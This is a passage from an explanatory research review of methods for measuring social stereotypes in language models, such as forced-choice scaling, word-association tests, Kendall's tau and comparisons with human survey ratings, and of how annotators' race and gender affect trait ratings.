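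Stories are an even more open-ended source. Giskard's *StereoTales* collected more than 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages and tested which characteristics appeared together unusually often. It produced a list of more than 1,500 associations rather than a score for every group on every trait, so its results are hard to compare with a survey.

### Forced choices between groups

Wu and colleagues propose replacing rating scales with comparisons. They asked a model which of two groups was warmer, or which was more competent. They presented each pair in both orders, since a model may choose a group because it comes first, and repeated the trials to estimate how often the model chose each group.

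To turn the choices into scores, they used a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. It assumes that each group *i* has a hidden score *u* on a dimension, and that each comparison includes some random noise, with standard deviation σ. The probability that group *i* beats group *j* is

$$P(i\succ j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_i-u_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If the model picks teachers over bankers as warmer in 84% of trials, teachers are about one unit of combined noise ahead. If it picks each half the time, their scores are equal. The researchers choose the scores that best fit all the comparisons together.

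Wu and colleagues checked the scores by using them to predict choices left out of the fitting. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the predictions were right about 95% of the time on both dimensions. For the smallest DeepSeek model, they were right only 69% of the time for warmth, rising to 84% when the model was prompted to reason first. High accuracy means that the model's choices are consistent with a single ranking, but that ranking can still differ from the one people would give.

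Wu and colleagues also cite the wider spread of their scores as an advantage over direct ratings, but this is less convincing because they rescaled the scores to have a standard deviation of 1. A better argument is that comparisons separate groups that would receive the same rating on a five-point scale. Some of that separation may be artificial, since a model that has to choose can't answer that two groups are equally warm. Forced choices also give only relative positions, so they can show that a model rates bankers as less warm than teachers, but not whether it rates bankers as cold. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, with 98 groups forming 4,753 pairs for each dimension.

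### Prompt wording, refusals and safety training

All of these methods are sensitive to the prompt. Jeoung and colleagues tested four versions of their prompt, with and without the instructions and the request to list keywords and reasons first. When they repeated the same version, a group's ratings typically varied by 3% to 5% of their average, compared with about 9% between versions. For a rating of 3, 9% is almost 0.3 points. Jeoung and colleagues call this consistent, and it is for many purposes, but it matters when a model places most groups within a point of each other, as the models tested by Ostrow and Lopez did.

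Instructions to report society's view clearly affect people's answers but may matter less for a model. In *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?* (2025), Nicolas and Caliskan asked for both personal and cultural stereotypes. The same dimensions appeared under both instructions, although some prompts changed how often a dimension came up. The similarity is not very surprising, since it is unclear what a personal stereotype would be for a model.

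Refusals are a bigger problem because they don't affect all groups equally. In the study by Jeoung and colleagues, Bard refused almost every question about poor Black people, while text-davinci-003 refused no more than about 5% of questions about any group. Bard's results for the longest prompt have no scores for Black people, white people or Asians, presumably for the same reason. Nicolas and Caliskan had to leave Black people out of their ChatGPT analysis because the model returned only warnings. An average over the remaining groups doesn't measure how the model rates the missing ones, which are often the groups an audit most needs to cover.

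Researchers can reduce refusals by changing the prompt, but the change may affect the ratings too. Jeoung and colleagues chose the prompt with the fewest refusals, and the alternatives produced five to six times as many. If a model answers only occasionally, its average rating also depends on which attempts produced a rating.

Safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful replies, can change the answers a model does give. Nicolas and Caliskan found that descriptions by ChatGPT and Mixtral were positive on average (0.19 and 0.26 on a scale from -1 to 1). Those by Llama 3, which they used in a version without chat training, were close to neutral (-0.03). This fits the idea that safety training makes models describe groups more positively, but the three models also differ in size and training data. Comparing one model before and after safety training would be a better test, but it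 would be hard to do with direct questions because this version of Llama 3 mostly failed to answer when asked for a number.

### Indirect tests

A model that has learned to answer direct questions politely may still hold the associations that the training was meant to suppress. Bai and colleagues used an indirect test to look for these associations in GPT-4. Before that, they gave the model three standard bias tests and found little or no bias. For instance, when a question didn't contain enough information to blame either of two people, GPT-4 gave the correct answer, that the information was insufficient, 98% of the time.

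They then gave eight models a word association test, adapted from one that psychologists use to measure associations people may not report. The model receives a list of words and two group labels and writes one of the labels after each word. For labels *a* and *b*, with the stereotypical words for each in sets *X_a* and *X_b*, the score is

$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(a,X_a)}{N(a,X_a)+N(a,X_b)}+\frac{N(b,X_b)}{N(b,X_a)+N(b,X_b)}-1$$

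where *N* counts the words from a set that the model gave that label. The score runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one reply, GPT-4 had to label 14 school subjects "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven it labelled "girl" were humanities and five of the seven it labelled "boy" were sciences, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", which is the maximum score of 1.

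Bai and colleagues tested eight models, all now old, including GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3 and three of Llama 2. Across these models, they found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes, and the larger models tended to show more bias. No model refused the task, presumably because sorting words looks harmless. However, Bai and colleagues ran the standard tests only on GPT-4, so the contrast between looking unbiased on those tests and forming biased associations is well established for that model but largely assumed for the others.

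Some of the perfect score for "black" and "white" may reflect the colour word "black" rather than associations with Black people, because English has long used the word for gloomy or evil things. The bias was smaller when Bai and colleagues used names of African origin instead.

In a second test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Much of the bias disappeared when the researchers instead asked yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. For example, GPT-4 endorsed female students studying science 91% of the time. Whether GPT-4 seems to hold the stereotype that science is for men depends partly on whether it has to choose between a man and a woman.

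Bai and colleagues also compared the word association test with a score based on embeddings. They used OpenAI's separate embedding models because GPT-4's own embeddings were not available. The two measures had a correlation of 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 after averaging the prompts for each stereotype. Their results partly agree, but researchers cannot safely use them interchangeably. Bommasani and Liang observe in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* that no measure of social bias in language technology is widely trusted.

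The meaning of a model's rating of a group depends on how researchers obtain it. A direct question is the most natural choice for comparison with a survey of perceived social views, because people and the model then answer the same question. An indirect test may reveal more about what the model learned, but the survey participants didn't take that test, so a mismatch with their ratings could come from the difference in tasks.

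## How closely models match the average human rating

Cao and colleagues used Kendall's tau and precision at 3 to measure how well a model's ratings agree with average human ratings. Both measures work even when the two sets of scores are on different scales.

### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings put pairs of items in the same order. With *n* items there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If *C* pairs are in the same order in both rankings, *D* pairs are in the opposite order and there are no ties, then

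$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here is an example with invented ratings of one group on four traits.

| Trait | People's average | People's rank | Model's score | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| powerful | 80 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| wealthy | 70 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| warm | 45 | 3 | -0.1 | 4 |
| trustworthy | 30 | 4 | 0.2 | 3 |

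Four traits make six pairs. Powerful and wealthy are in opposite order in the two rankings, as are warm and trustworthy, but the other four pairs are in the same order. Tau is therefore (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which is 67% in this example. A τ of 0.2 means about 60% of pairs are in the same order, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing.

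Tau doesn't account for how far apart two ratings are. Reversing two traits that people rated 61 and 60 lowers a model's score as much as reversing two that they rated 90 and 10. Because averages of 20 ratings are imprecise, even a model that had learned the stereotypes perfectly would probably score below 1.

Most later studies report Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, or Spearman's correlation, which does the same for ranks. Both also run from -1 to 1 but usually give larger numbers than tau for the same data. If the scores are normally distributed, a tau of 0.2 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.3.

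### Precision at 3

Precision at 3 looks only at the model's strongest associations. Cao and colleagues calculated it for each target group in three steps:

1. Take the three trait pairs with the model's highest scores, and find the share that people rated above 50.
2. Take the three with the lowest scores, and find the share that people rated below 50.
3. Average the two shares.

The lowest scores count as strong associations because each trait has two ends. For example, a very low score on powerless–powerful means the model associates the group with "powerless".

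A model that chose at random would score 0.5 on average. If people rate 12 of the 16 traits above 50, for example, each trait picked at random for the top three has a 75% chance of being right, and each one picked for the bottom three has a 25% chance, which averages to 50%. The same holds for any split, because if people rate a share *p* of the traits above 50, random top picks are right with probability *p* and random bottom picks with probability 1 − *p*.

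With the sensitivity test (SeT), all three of RoBERTa's top traits for women agreed with the human ratings and none of its bottom three did. For unemployed people, all of the bottom three agreed and none of the top three did. This would happen if people rated women above 50 on almost every trait and unemployed people below 50 on almost every trait. Both groups get a precision of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Using only the top traits would make the model look perfect for women, so it is important to use the bottom traits as well.

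### The results for BERT and RoBERTa

The table shows the overall results for the 25 target groups.

| Score | Tau, RoBERTa | Tau, BERT | Precision at 3, RoBERTa | Precision at 3, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEAT | 0.019 | 0.111 | 0.500 | 0.587 |
| ILPS, original | 0.169 | 0.094 | 0.620 | 0.533 |
| ILPS, adjusted for split words | 0.175 | 0.015 | 0.653 | 0.560 |
| SeT | 0.199 | 0.116 | 0.653 | 0.613 |

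The best combination was RoBERTa with SeT. Its tau of 0.199 means it put about 60% of trait pairs in the same order as the human ratings. Its precision of 0.653 means about four of its six strongest associations for a typical group were on the right side of the midpoint, compared with three for random guessing.

Cao and colleagues describe this agreement as moderate, on a scale where a tau from 0.20 to 0.29 is moderate and one from 0.10 to 0.19 is weak. That label is generous because it depends on the four groups they used to choose the test sentences (Asian people, Black people, Hispanic people and immigrants), which have an average tau of 0.35. Without them, the overall figure falls to 0.174, which is weak on the same scale.

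SeT's advantage over the older method also almost disappears. For the remaining 21 groups, the adjusted ILPS has a tau of 0.173 with RoBERTa, only 0.001 lower than SeT's. SeT may still be better in principle, but these results don't show that it matches human ratings better.

BERT dates from 2018 and RoBERTa from 2019, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

### Differences between target groups

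Tau varies widely across the 25 target groups, and the overall tau is close to the average of their values. The table gives some of these values, all measured with SeT.

| Target group | Tau, RoBERTa | Pairs in the same order, RoBERTa | Tau, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly people | 0.70 | 85% | 0.40 |
| Hispanic people | 0.48 | 74% | 0.28 |
| Black people | 0.39 | 70% | 0.21 |
| Muslim people | 0.25 | 63% | -0.23 |
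| Unemployed people | 0.05 | 53% | 0.50 |
| Jewish people | 0.03 | 52% | -0.10 |
| White people | -0.03 | 48% | -0.22 |
| Mormons | -0.08 | 46% | 0.28 |

It is tempting to conclude that RoBERTa learned the American stereotype of elderly people but not that of Jewish people. However, 16 traits are too few to measure tau precisely. For two unrelated rankings of *n* items, tau has a standard deviation of

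$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

which is about 0.19 for 16 traits. The standard deviation of RoBERTa's 25 values is 0.17. Differences this large could arise by chance even if the model matched every group equally well. The two models also disagree about which groups are easy. Unemployed people, for example, are one of the best groups for BERT and one of the worst for RoBERTa.

Elderly people are the most convincing exception. RoBERTa's tau for them is also high with both versions of ILPS (0.65 and 0.53), and BERT's is well above its average. A low tau is harder to interpret, because the model may not have the stereotype, or people's average ratings may be so close together that their order is mostly noise.

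### Order, level and spread

Instruction-tuned models can answer on the same scale as people, so researchers can compare the scores themselves as well as their order. Two sets of scores can differ in order, in level (how high they are on average) and in spread (how far apart the scores within each set are). The table shows invented ratings of four groups by people and by three models. Each model's ratings differ from people's in only one of these ways.

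| | People | Kinder model | More extreme model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| Group B | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 3.0 |
| Group C | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| Group D | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.25 | 2.0 |
| Kendall's tau with people | | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| Mean squared difference from people | | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.25 |

The last row is the average of the squared gaps between the model's ratings and people's. It splits exactly into three parts. If *x* stands for the human ratings and *y* for the model's, with means x̄ and ȳ, standard deviations *s* and Pearson correlation *r*, then

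$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2=(\bar x-\bar y)^2+(s_x-s_y)^2+2s_xs_y(1-r)$$

The first part comes from a difference in level and the second from a difference in spread. Only the third depends on the correlation, and it shrinks to zero as *r* approaches 1. A correlation of 0.98 therefore shows that the third part is small, but not how large the other two are.

Studies that compare instruction-tuned models with people measure different things. Jeoung and colleagues and Ostrow and Lopez compared ratings of social groups. In *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) also studied groups, but scored free descriptions instead of asking for ratings. Mahmud and colleagues compared ratings of individuals, and Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, compared ratings of harm.

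| Study | What people and models rated or described | Source of human ratings | Models compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeoung and colleagues | 24 social groups | the 2002 survey by Fiske and colleagues | 3 |
| Ostrow and Lopez | 7 gender and sexuality groups | 97 new participants | 3 |
| Nicolas and Caliskan | 87 social categories | earlier surveys | 2 |
| Mahmud and colleagues | 6 imaginary people | 198 new participants | 14 |
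| Giskard | harm of 1,580 associations | 247 new participants | 23 |

None of these studies repeats the comparison by Cao and colleagues, who ranked 16 traits within each group. Most rank groups, people or associations on one scale. A model could correctly predict that people see the rich as colder than the elderly but fail to predict whether they see the rich as more "modern" than "confident", so a higher correlation in a newer study doesn't prove that models have improved.

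### Ratings of individuals

Agreement is highest for ratings of individuals. Mahmud and colleagues wrote profiles of six imaginary employees at an AI start-up, two designed to be socially attractive, two mixed and two unattractive. People and models answered the same five questions about how much they would like each person socially, on a scale from 1 to 7. About half the participants read the original profiles, and the others read versions with the gender of the names and pronouns swapped. The researchers tested 34 models, but 20 rated only an earlier, longer set of profiles that the participants never saw.

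The Pearson correlation between the average human and model ratings was 0.98 for both the original and the swapped profiles. Spearman's correlation was 0.89 for the original profiles and 0.94 for the swapped ones. With six profiles, 0.94 means that one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order.

The scores themselves were less similar, as the averages for the swapped profiles show.

| Profiles | People | Models | Difference |
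|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 5.57 | 6.23 | +0.66 |
| Mixed | 4.31 | 4.18 | -0.13 |
| Unattractive | 2.79 | 2.22 | -0.57 |

People and models gave almost the same average rating overall (4.22 and 4.21), but the gap between attractive and unattractive profiles was 4.0 points for the models and 2.8 for people. By the formula, spread accounts for about 97% of the mean squared difference across these three rows. The original profiles show a similar pattern, with the models' ratings about half a point higher than people's for attractive profiles and half a point lower for unattractive ones.

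This was an easy test of order, because a rater who recognised the three levels but got the order wrong within each would still have a Spearman correlation of 0.83. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that the small, structured set of profiles may have contributed to the strong agreement.

People and models did disagree about one profile, called Theo or Thea depending on the version, which the models rated less favorably. People ranked Theo above another employee, Priya, while the models ranked Priya higher. Mahmud and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models gave more weight to Theo's limited warmth and inconsistent availability.

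The human averages were also unusually reliable because about 100 people rated each version of a profile. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the averages scored 0.99, while individual participants agreed with one another only moderately, at about 0.55. The models therefore matched the average human rating much better than one participant would typically match another.

### Ratings of social groups

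Jeoung and colleagues asked their three models about the groups in Fiske and colleagues' survey and, as in that survey, sorted the answers into five clusters. The table compares the results for five groups. Each cell gives the average competence and then the average warmth of the cluster that contains the group, not the group's own scores.

| Group | People in 2002 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Bard |
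|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich people | 4.29, 3.23 | 4.09, 3.33 | 3.86, 3.08 | 3.97, 2.36 |
| Elderly people | 2.28, 3.73 | 3.35, 3.66 | 3.03, 3.73 | 3.49, 4.18 |
| Disabled people | 2.28, 3.73 | 3.02, 3.33 | 2.22, 2.68 | 3.49, 4.18 |
| Homeless people | 1.97, 2.42 | 2.51, 2.64 | 2.22, 2.68 | 2.08, 2.68 |
| Black people | 3.16, 3.14 | 3.02, 3.33 | 2.22, 2.68 | 3.49, 4.18 |

All three models reproduced the broad pattern for rich, elderly and homeless people. They also gave more favorable ratings than the survey respondents to the two groups seen as least competent in this part of the table. The models' clusters containing elderly people averaged at least 3.03 for competence, compared with 2.28 in the survey, and their clusters containing homeless people were higher than the survey on both dimensions.

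The models matched the survey ratings less closely for disabled people and Black people. GPT-3.5 put both groups in its lowest cluster, with homeless people and welfare recipients, although survey participants had rated disabled people as warm and Black people as average. Bard put them in a warm and fairly competent cluster. Only text-davinci-003 placed Black people roughly where the survey did.

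Clusters are a coarse way to compare ratings. The method always produces five clusters, even if the groups don't naturally fall into five, and a small change in a group's score can move it from one to another. Ostrow and Lopez say this work established a correlation between the models and the survey, but Jeoung and colleagues report no overall correlation with its ratings. The models' training data may also have included the survey's findings, which are among the best known in social psychology, so a model could place elderly people correctly by drawing on textbooks about stereotypes.

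Jeoung and colleagues also checked whether the models' ratings correlated with each other in the same way as people's. In the study by Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, people were more inclined to help groups they saw as warmer, with a correlation of 0.73. In the three models, the correlation ranged from 0.63 to 0.66. Competence was almost uncorrelated with helping in the human data (0.08), but the correlation was 0.39 for text-davinci-003 and 0.32 for GPT-3.5. This may be because these two models partly sorted groups into well-regarded and badly regarded ones, and rated the well-regarded ones better on everything.

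To avoid the problem of well-known answers for some groups, Ostrow and Lopez collected new ratings, including ratings of nonbinary, bisexual, lesbian and heterosexual people, whom the older surveys had left out. Each of the 97 participants rated each group on a trait, chose the most descriptive trait from a list and gave keywords.

GPT's and LLaMA's ratings reproduced the main features of the human ratings. In both, nonbinary people, women, heterosexual people and men stood apart from the rest in the same relative positions, while bisexual people, gay men and lesbians were close together in the middle. Ostrow and Lopez describe the rank correlations between models and people as strong for competence and moderate for warmth. But with only seven groups, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so a moderate correlation for warmth could easily be chance.

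The models' ratings were higher and closer together than people's, and the keywords differed similarly in tone. For nonbinary people, the participants' most frequent words were "confused", "weird", "brave", "lost" and "weak". GPT's were "inclusive", "diverse", "empathetic", "courageous" and "progressive". Both lists describe a group that departs from convention, but most readers would find only the first hostile.

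These models rated social groups as more alike than people did, whereas the models tested by Mahmud and colleagues exaggerated the differences between individuals. A plausible explanation is that developers train models to avoid disparaging social groups, but not to avoid criticising a person described as aggressive or selfish. This is only a guess, because the studies used different models and scales, but the contrasting results are a reason not to assume that models are always milder than people.

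Timing may also explain some of the difference. Ostrow and Lopez ran their survey in the summer of 2024 and suggest that polarised news coverage may have affected how participants thought society saw sexual and gender minorities. The models had learned from text written over many years.

### Free descriptions of groups

Nicolas and Caliskan compared the characteristics that models associated with 87 social categories with those that Americans had listed in earlier research. They used the same dictionaries to score both sets for direction (whether the characteristics fall at the high or low end of a dimension) and prevalence (how many of them concern that dimension). They prompted ChatGPT to list characteristics. For SBERT, an older model that turns text into embeddings, they took the words closest to each category.

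| Correlation with people's descriptions | ChatGPT | SBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, direction | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Competence, direction | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Warmth, prevalence | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Competence, prevalence | 0.50 | 0.22 |

If the scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.50 would mean that people and ChatGPT put about two thirds of pairs in the same order. That is clearly better than chance but not nearly good enough to replace a survey. The agreement is also partly specific to each dimension. ChatGPT's direction score for warmth correlated only 0.16 with people's score for competence, so the model did more than separate liked groups from disliked ones.

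ChatGPT's descriptions also partly predicted how favourably people rated each category overall. Direction scores from its lists explained 17% of the variation in these ratings. Adding prevalence raised this to 23%, and allowing direction to matter more when a dimension was prevalent raised it to 32%. For example, the warmth or coldness of ChatGPT's words predicted people's attitude to a category better when many of the words concerned warmth. Comparing only high and low ratings therefore misses some of what people and models have in common.

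Nicolas and Caliskan's later work on 14 stereotype dimensions included the newer ChatGPT 4.5. The dimensions include morality and ability, which relate to warmth and competence, as well as appearance, health, family, emotion and geography. People and models used the same dimensions in their descriptions, but at different frequencies. This overlap is weak evidence that models match people, since almost any long description of people will mention their health, work or family.

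### Ratings of harm

For *StereoTales*, Giskard asked people and models to judge associations that appeared unusually often in stories those models had written. One example, found in the stories of 12 of the 23 models, was the association between Jewish characters and financial professions. Participants in the United Kingdom rated whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Each model answered the same question three times.

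The results show whether models and people object to the same things. The scores are not trait ratings, because a model that gives the association between Jewish people and finance a 5 has recognised a stereotype, which is different from holding it.

Across the 1,580 associations, the average human and model ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.64 and a Spearman correlation of 0.62. The models' average was about 0.11 points lower, a small difference on a five-point scale. The model ratings are averages over all 23 models, so the correlation doesn't measure how closely any single model matches the human ratings. Only about eight people rated each association, which makes the human averages quite noisy and probably makes the correlation lower than it would be with a larger panel.

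The models gave the top rating of 5 about a third as often as people did, but their average ratings of the associations were more widely spread because people disagreed with one another more. If half the participants give an association a 1 and the other half a 5, the average is 3, the middle of the scale. If every model gives it a 4, the average is 4, which is farther from the middle. Models can therefore seem less extreme than people in single answers but more extreme in averages.

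Differences for some individual attributes were larger than the small difference in level, but they partly cancelled out. The models rated associations involving age, religion, income, education, employment, immigration status and several other attributes as less harmful than the participants did, by between 0.13 and 0.31 points. They rated associations involving gender as more harmful, by 0.12 points. After Giskard adjusted for each model's overall harshness, models from different developers showed much the same pattern.

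Giskard suggests that models are more cautious about gender because fairness research and safety training have focused on it. This is plausible, but the comparison depends on the panel, which was about 90% white and entirely British. A different panel might have found gender associations more harmful and income associations less harmful, in which case the models would appear to have different blind spots.

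Education, employment and income were among the attributes that appeared most often in the harmful associations in the models' own stories, and also among those whose harm the models underestimated. A developer who used these models to check the text they generate would be relying on their judgement where it differed most from the participants'.

### More recent models

All the direct comparisons of models' group scores with human ratings use models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models have rated social groups, but the evidence about how well their ratings match people's is less direct.

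*StereoTales* includes recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but only for ratings of harm. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the residents of 34 Chinese regions on warmth and competence, but the researchers collected no human ratings. The models agreed closely with one another, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.76 for warmth and 0.88 for competence. This is weak evidence that they agree with people, since models that learn from similar text could all make the same mistake.

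The models' competence ratings also tracked the size of each region's economy, with an average correlation of 0.81. This resembles the link between status and perceived competence in surveys of people. But a model could produce this correlation by relying on economic facts, even if its ratings didn't match what people in China think of particular regions.

In the same research, GLM-5.2's average rating fell by 0.47 points for warmth and 0.74 for competence when the researchers switched from Chinese to English prompts. The order of the regions changed much less, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.83 between the two languages. Comparing this model's average ratings with those from a human survey could therefore lead to quite different conclusions depending on the prompt language.

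The closest recent comparison of model and human ratings is about ways of speaking. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) asked people and models to rate Standard Dutch and Straattaal, a variety that both humans and models associated with people from a migration background. Correlations between average human and model ratings, calculated separately for each variety, ranged from 0.37 for Gemma-3-27B to 0.94 for GPT-5.1.

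Agreement was much less dependable when the researchers subtracted the ratings of Standard Dutch from those of Straattaal. Correlations for this difference ranged from -0.54 to 0.71, so at least one model tended to get the contrast backwards. People and a model might both give higher ratings for "friendly" than for "rich" to speakers of either variety. This shared pattern would raise the correlation for each variety but would cancel out in the subtraction. The difference is therefore a better test of a stereotype, because it shows whether a model contrasts the two groups of speakers as people do.

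## How an annotator's race and gender affect trait ratings

An average human rating can hide systematic disagreement between annotator groups. Psychologists compared ratings by Black and white annotators, and by men and women, decades before researchers asked language models to rate social groups. Most of these psychologists asked annotators for their own beliefs, so their results apply only indirectly to surveys that ask how annotators think society views a group, such as the one by Cao and colleagues.

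### Comparing two annotator groups

If women rate women as more competent than men do, they may think especially well of their own gender, or they may give everyone higher ratings. To tell these apart, researchers need both annotator groups to rate both target groups. Let *r_XY* be the average rating that annotators from group *X* give to target group *Y*. A simple measure of own-group favouring is

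$$G=(r_{AA}-r_{AB})-(r_{BA}-r_{BB})$$

The table shows how *G* behaves with invented ratings from 0 to 100.

| Pattern | A rates A | A rates B | B rates A | B rates B | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both favour their own group | 70 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| A gives everyone higher ratings | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Everyone thinks better of A | 70 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| Only A favours its own group | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
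| Everyone thinks better of A, but A uses more of the scale | 80 | 40 | 70 | 50 | 20 |

*G* is zero when one annotator group is simply more generous, or when everyone agrees that one target group is better. But the last two rows have the same *G* for different reasons, so readers also need the four averages.

### Black and white annotators

Judd, Park and colleagues (1995), in *Stereotypes and Ethnocentrism*, studied Black and white Americans' personal beliefs about both groups. In their first study, 46 Black and 48 white first-year students at the University of Colorado estimated what percentage of Black and of white first-years there had each of 17 attributes, such as being athletic or self-centered. In the second, 52 Black and 52 white students did the same for Black and white Americans in general, with a new list of attributes. The researchers also analysed a survey of 137 Black and 217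 white adults in Cincinnati.

The table gives the average percentage for favourable attributes minus the average for unfavourable ones, so a higher number means a more positive view.

| Annotators and targets | Black annotators on Black people | Black annotators on white people | White annotators on Black people | White annotators on white people | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, on fellow students | 22.4 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 12.9 | 14.1 |
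| Students, on Americans in general | 23.3 | 14.2 | 20.9 | 13.2 | 1.4 |
| Cincinnati adults, on people in the city | 19.3 | 12.5 | 15.2 | 24.7 | 16.3 |

In Cincinnati, both groups of annotators favoured their own group. At the university, only the Black students did, while the white students rated Black people slightly more positively than white people. Judging from the test statistics, favouring one's own group accounted for about 18% of the variation that the other effects did not explain in the first study, less than 1% in the second and 16% in Cincinnati.

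In the second study, Black students rated Black Americans 9.1 points more positively than white Americans, and white students rated them 7.7 points more positively. Judd and colleagues treat the Black students' ratings as another case of people favouring their own group, but that is doubtful because the two groups of students mostly agreed. The same students' free descriptions are better evidence of own-group favouring, because in them Black students were more favourable to Black Americans, while white students were about equally favourable to both groups.

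Black and white students differed much more in their feelings towards each group than in their beliefs about its traits. They also rated how warmly they felt towards each group, from 0 to 100. In the first study, Black students averaged 93.0 for Black people and 59.6 for white people, while white students averaged 65.5 and 77.2. *G* was therefore 45, compared with 39 in the second study. People can evidently feel closer to their own group without believing that its members have better traits. Asking annotators how warm a group is could therefore produce a very different gap between annotator groups than asking how warmly they feel towards it.

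The white students were not typical of white Americans. In the 1990 General Social Survey, a national survey, large proportions of white respondents rated Black and Hispanic people as having fewer positive qualities than white people (Bobo and Kluegel, 1991, *Modern American Prejudice*).

Age may explain part of the contrast. In Cincinnati, white participants under 30 tended to favour their own group less than older white participants did, while Black participants under 30 favoured theirs more than their elders did. Only the trend among Black participants was statistically reliable on its own. Judd and colleagues concluded that the younger generations were moving in opposite directions, but a single survey can't show whether the differences come from when people were born or from how old they were at the time. The participants who were under 30 are now about 50 or older, so these results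 are a poor guide to young annotators today.

### Men and women as annotators

Hentschel, Heilman and Peus (2019), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes*, asked 628 American online workers to rate men in general, women in general or themselves from 1 to 7, based on their personal beliefs. They measured agency with 15 items, including "competent", "assertive" and "self-reliant", so their concept of agency is broader than the ABC model's. They measured communality, which is close to warmth, with 11 items, such as "kind" and "likeable".

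In the table, *d* is the difference between female and male annotators' average ratings, divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings. It was calculated for this report from the published averages. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Trait and target group | Rated by men | Rated by women | Difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency of women | 4.15 | 4.75 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
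| Agency of men | 4.58 | 4.85 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Communality of women | 4.86 | 5.17 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Communality of men | 4.01 | 4.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Male and female annotators disagreed most about women's agency, especially their competence as leaders. Male annotators rated women's leadership competence at 4.20 and men's at 4.64. Female annotators rated the two almost equally, at 4.93 for women and 5.01 for men. Both groups of annotators rated women as less assertive than men, but the gap was wider among male annotators.

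Female annotators clearly gave higher agency ratings than male annotators overall, and their ratings of men were also somewhat higher. The evidence that they favoured women in particular is weaker than it looks in the table, because *G* for agency is only 0.33 and the statistical test for a difference of this kind was not significant (p = 0.13).

The self-ratings make it less likely that women simply tended to give high numbers. Women rated their own agency at 4.73, slightly below men's self-rating of 4.93. For leadership competence, women gave themselves 4.45 but gave women in general 4.93, so their favourable view of women as leaders did not just reflect how they saw themselves.

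Male and female annotators largely agreed that women are more communal than men. Male annotators rated women 0.85 points higher than men on communality, and female annotators rated them 1.13 points higher. Both gaps are larger than any difference between the annotator groups in the table. Neither group saw a significant difference between men and women in competence in carrying out tasks, which Hentschel and colleagues scored separately from leadership.

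More recent evidence from young people is similar for agency but not for communality. In *Do Youth Dream of Gender Stereotypes?* (2023), respondents selected attributes to describe women, and male and female respondents differed on nine of the 14. Women chose "enterprising" and "independent" more often, and these differences were the largest but still modest (Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was 0.20 and 0.19). Men were more likely to choose "sensitive, affectionate" (24.5% against 18.5%), whereas in the American ratings women gave women higher scores for emotional sensitivity. This may be because a person choosing from a list can pick "independent" instead of "sensitive", while a person filling in rating scales can give both a high score.

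Opinion polls help show how widely people share these beliefs. *Gender Stereotypes Have Changed* (Eagly, Nater and colleagues, 2020) combined 16 nationally representative American polls from 1946 to 2018, with 30,093 adults. Respondents said whether each trait was more true of women, more true of men or equally true of both. This format removes the problem of annotators who rate everyone generously, because they can answer "equally true".

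Eagly, writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, reports that 86% of respondents in 2018 considered women and men equally intelligent, 9% considered women more intelligent and 5% considered men more intelligent. These totals limit how far male and female respondents can have disagreed. Men are about half of the adult population, so at most about one man in ten can have considered men more intelligent, even if no women did. Likewise, at most about one woman in five can have considered women more intelligent.

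Over the seven decades, the belief that women are more compassionate and affectionate grew stronger, and the belief that men are more ambitious and aggressive changed little, so beliefs about personality did not make a similar move towards equality. The agreement between male and female annotators about communality therefore reflects a long-standing and widespread belief.

Most of this research treats race and gender separately. In the survey by Hentschel and colleagues, about 44 participants (7%) were Black, and they were divided among three versions of the questionnaire. The survey had too few participants from racial minorities to compare annotators by race, so we can't tell from its results whether Black women rate women the same way white women do.

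### Beliefs about what society thinks

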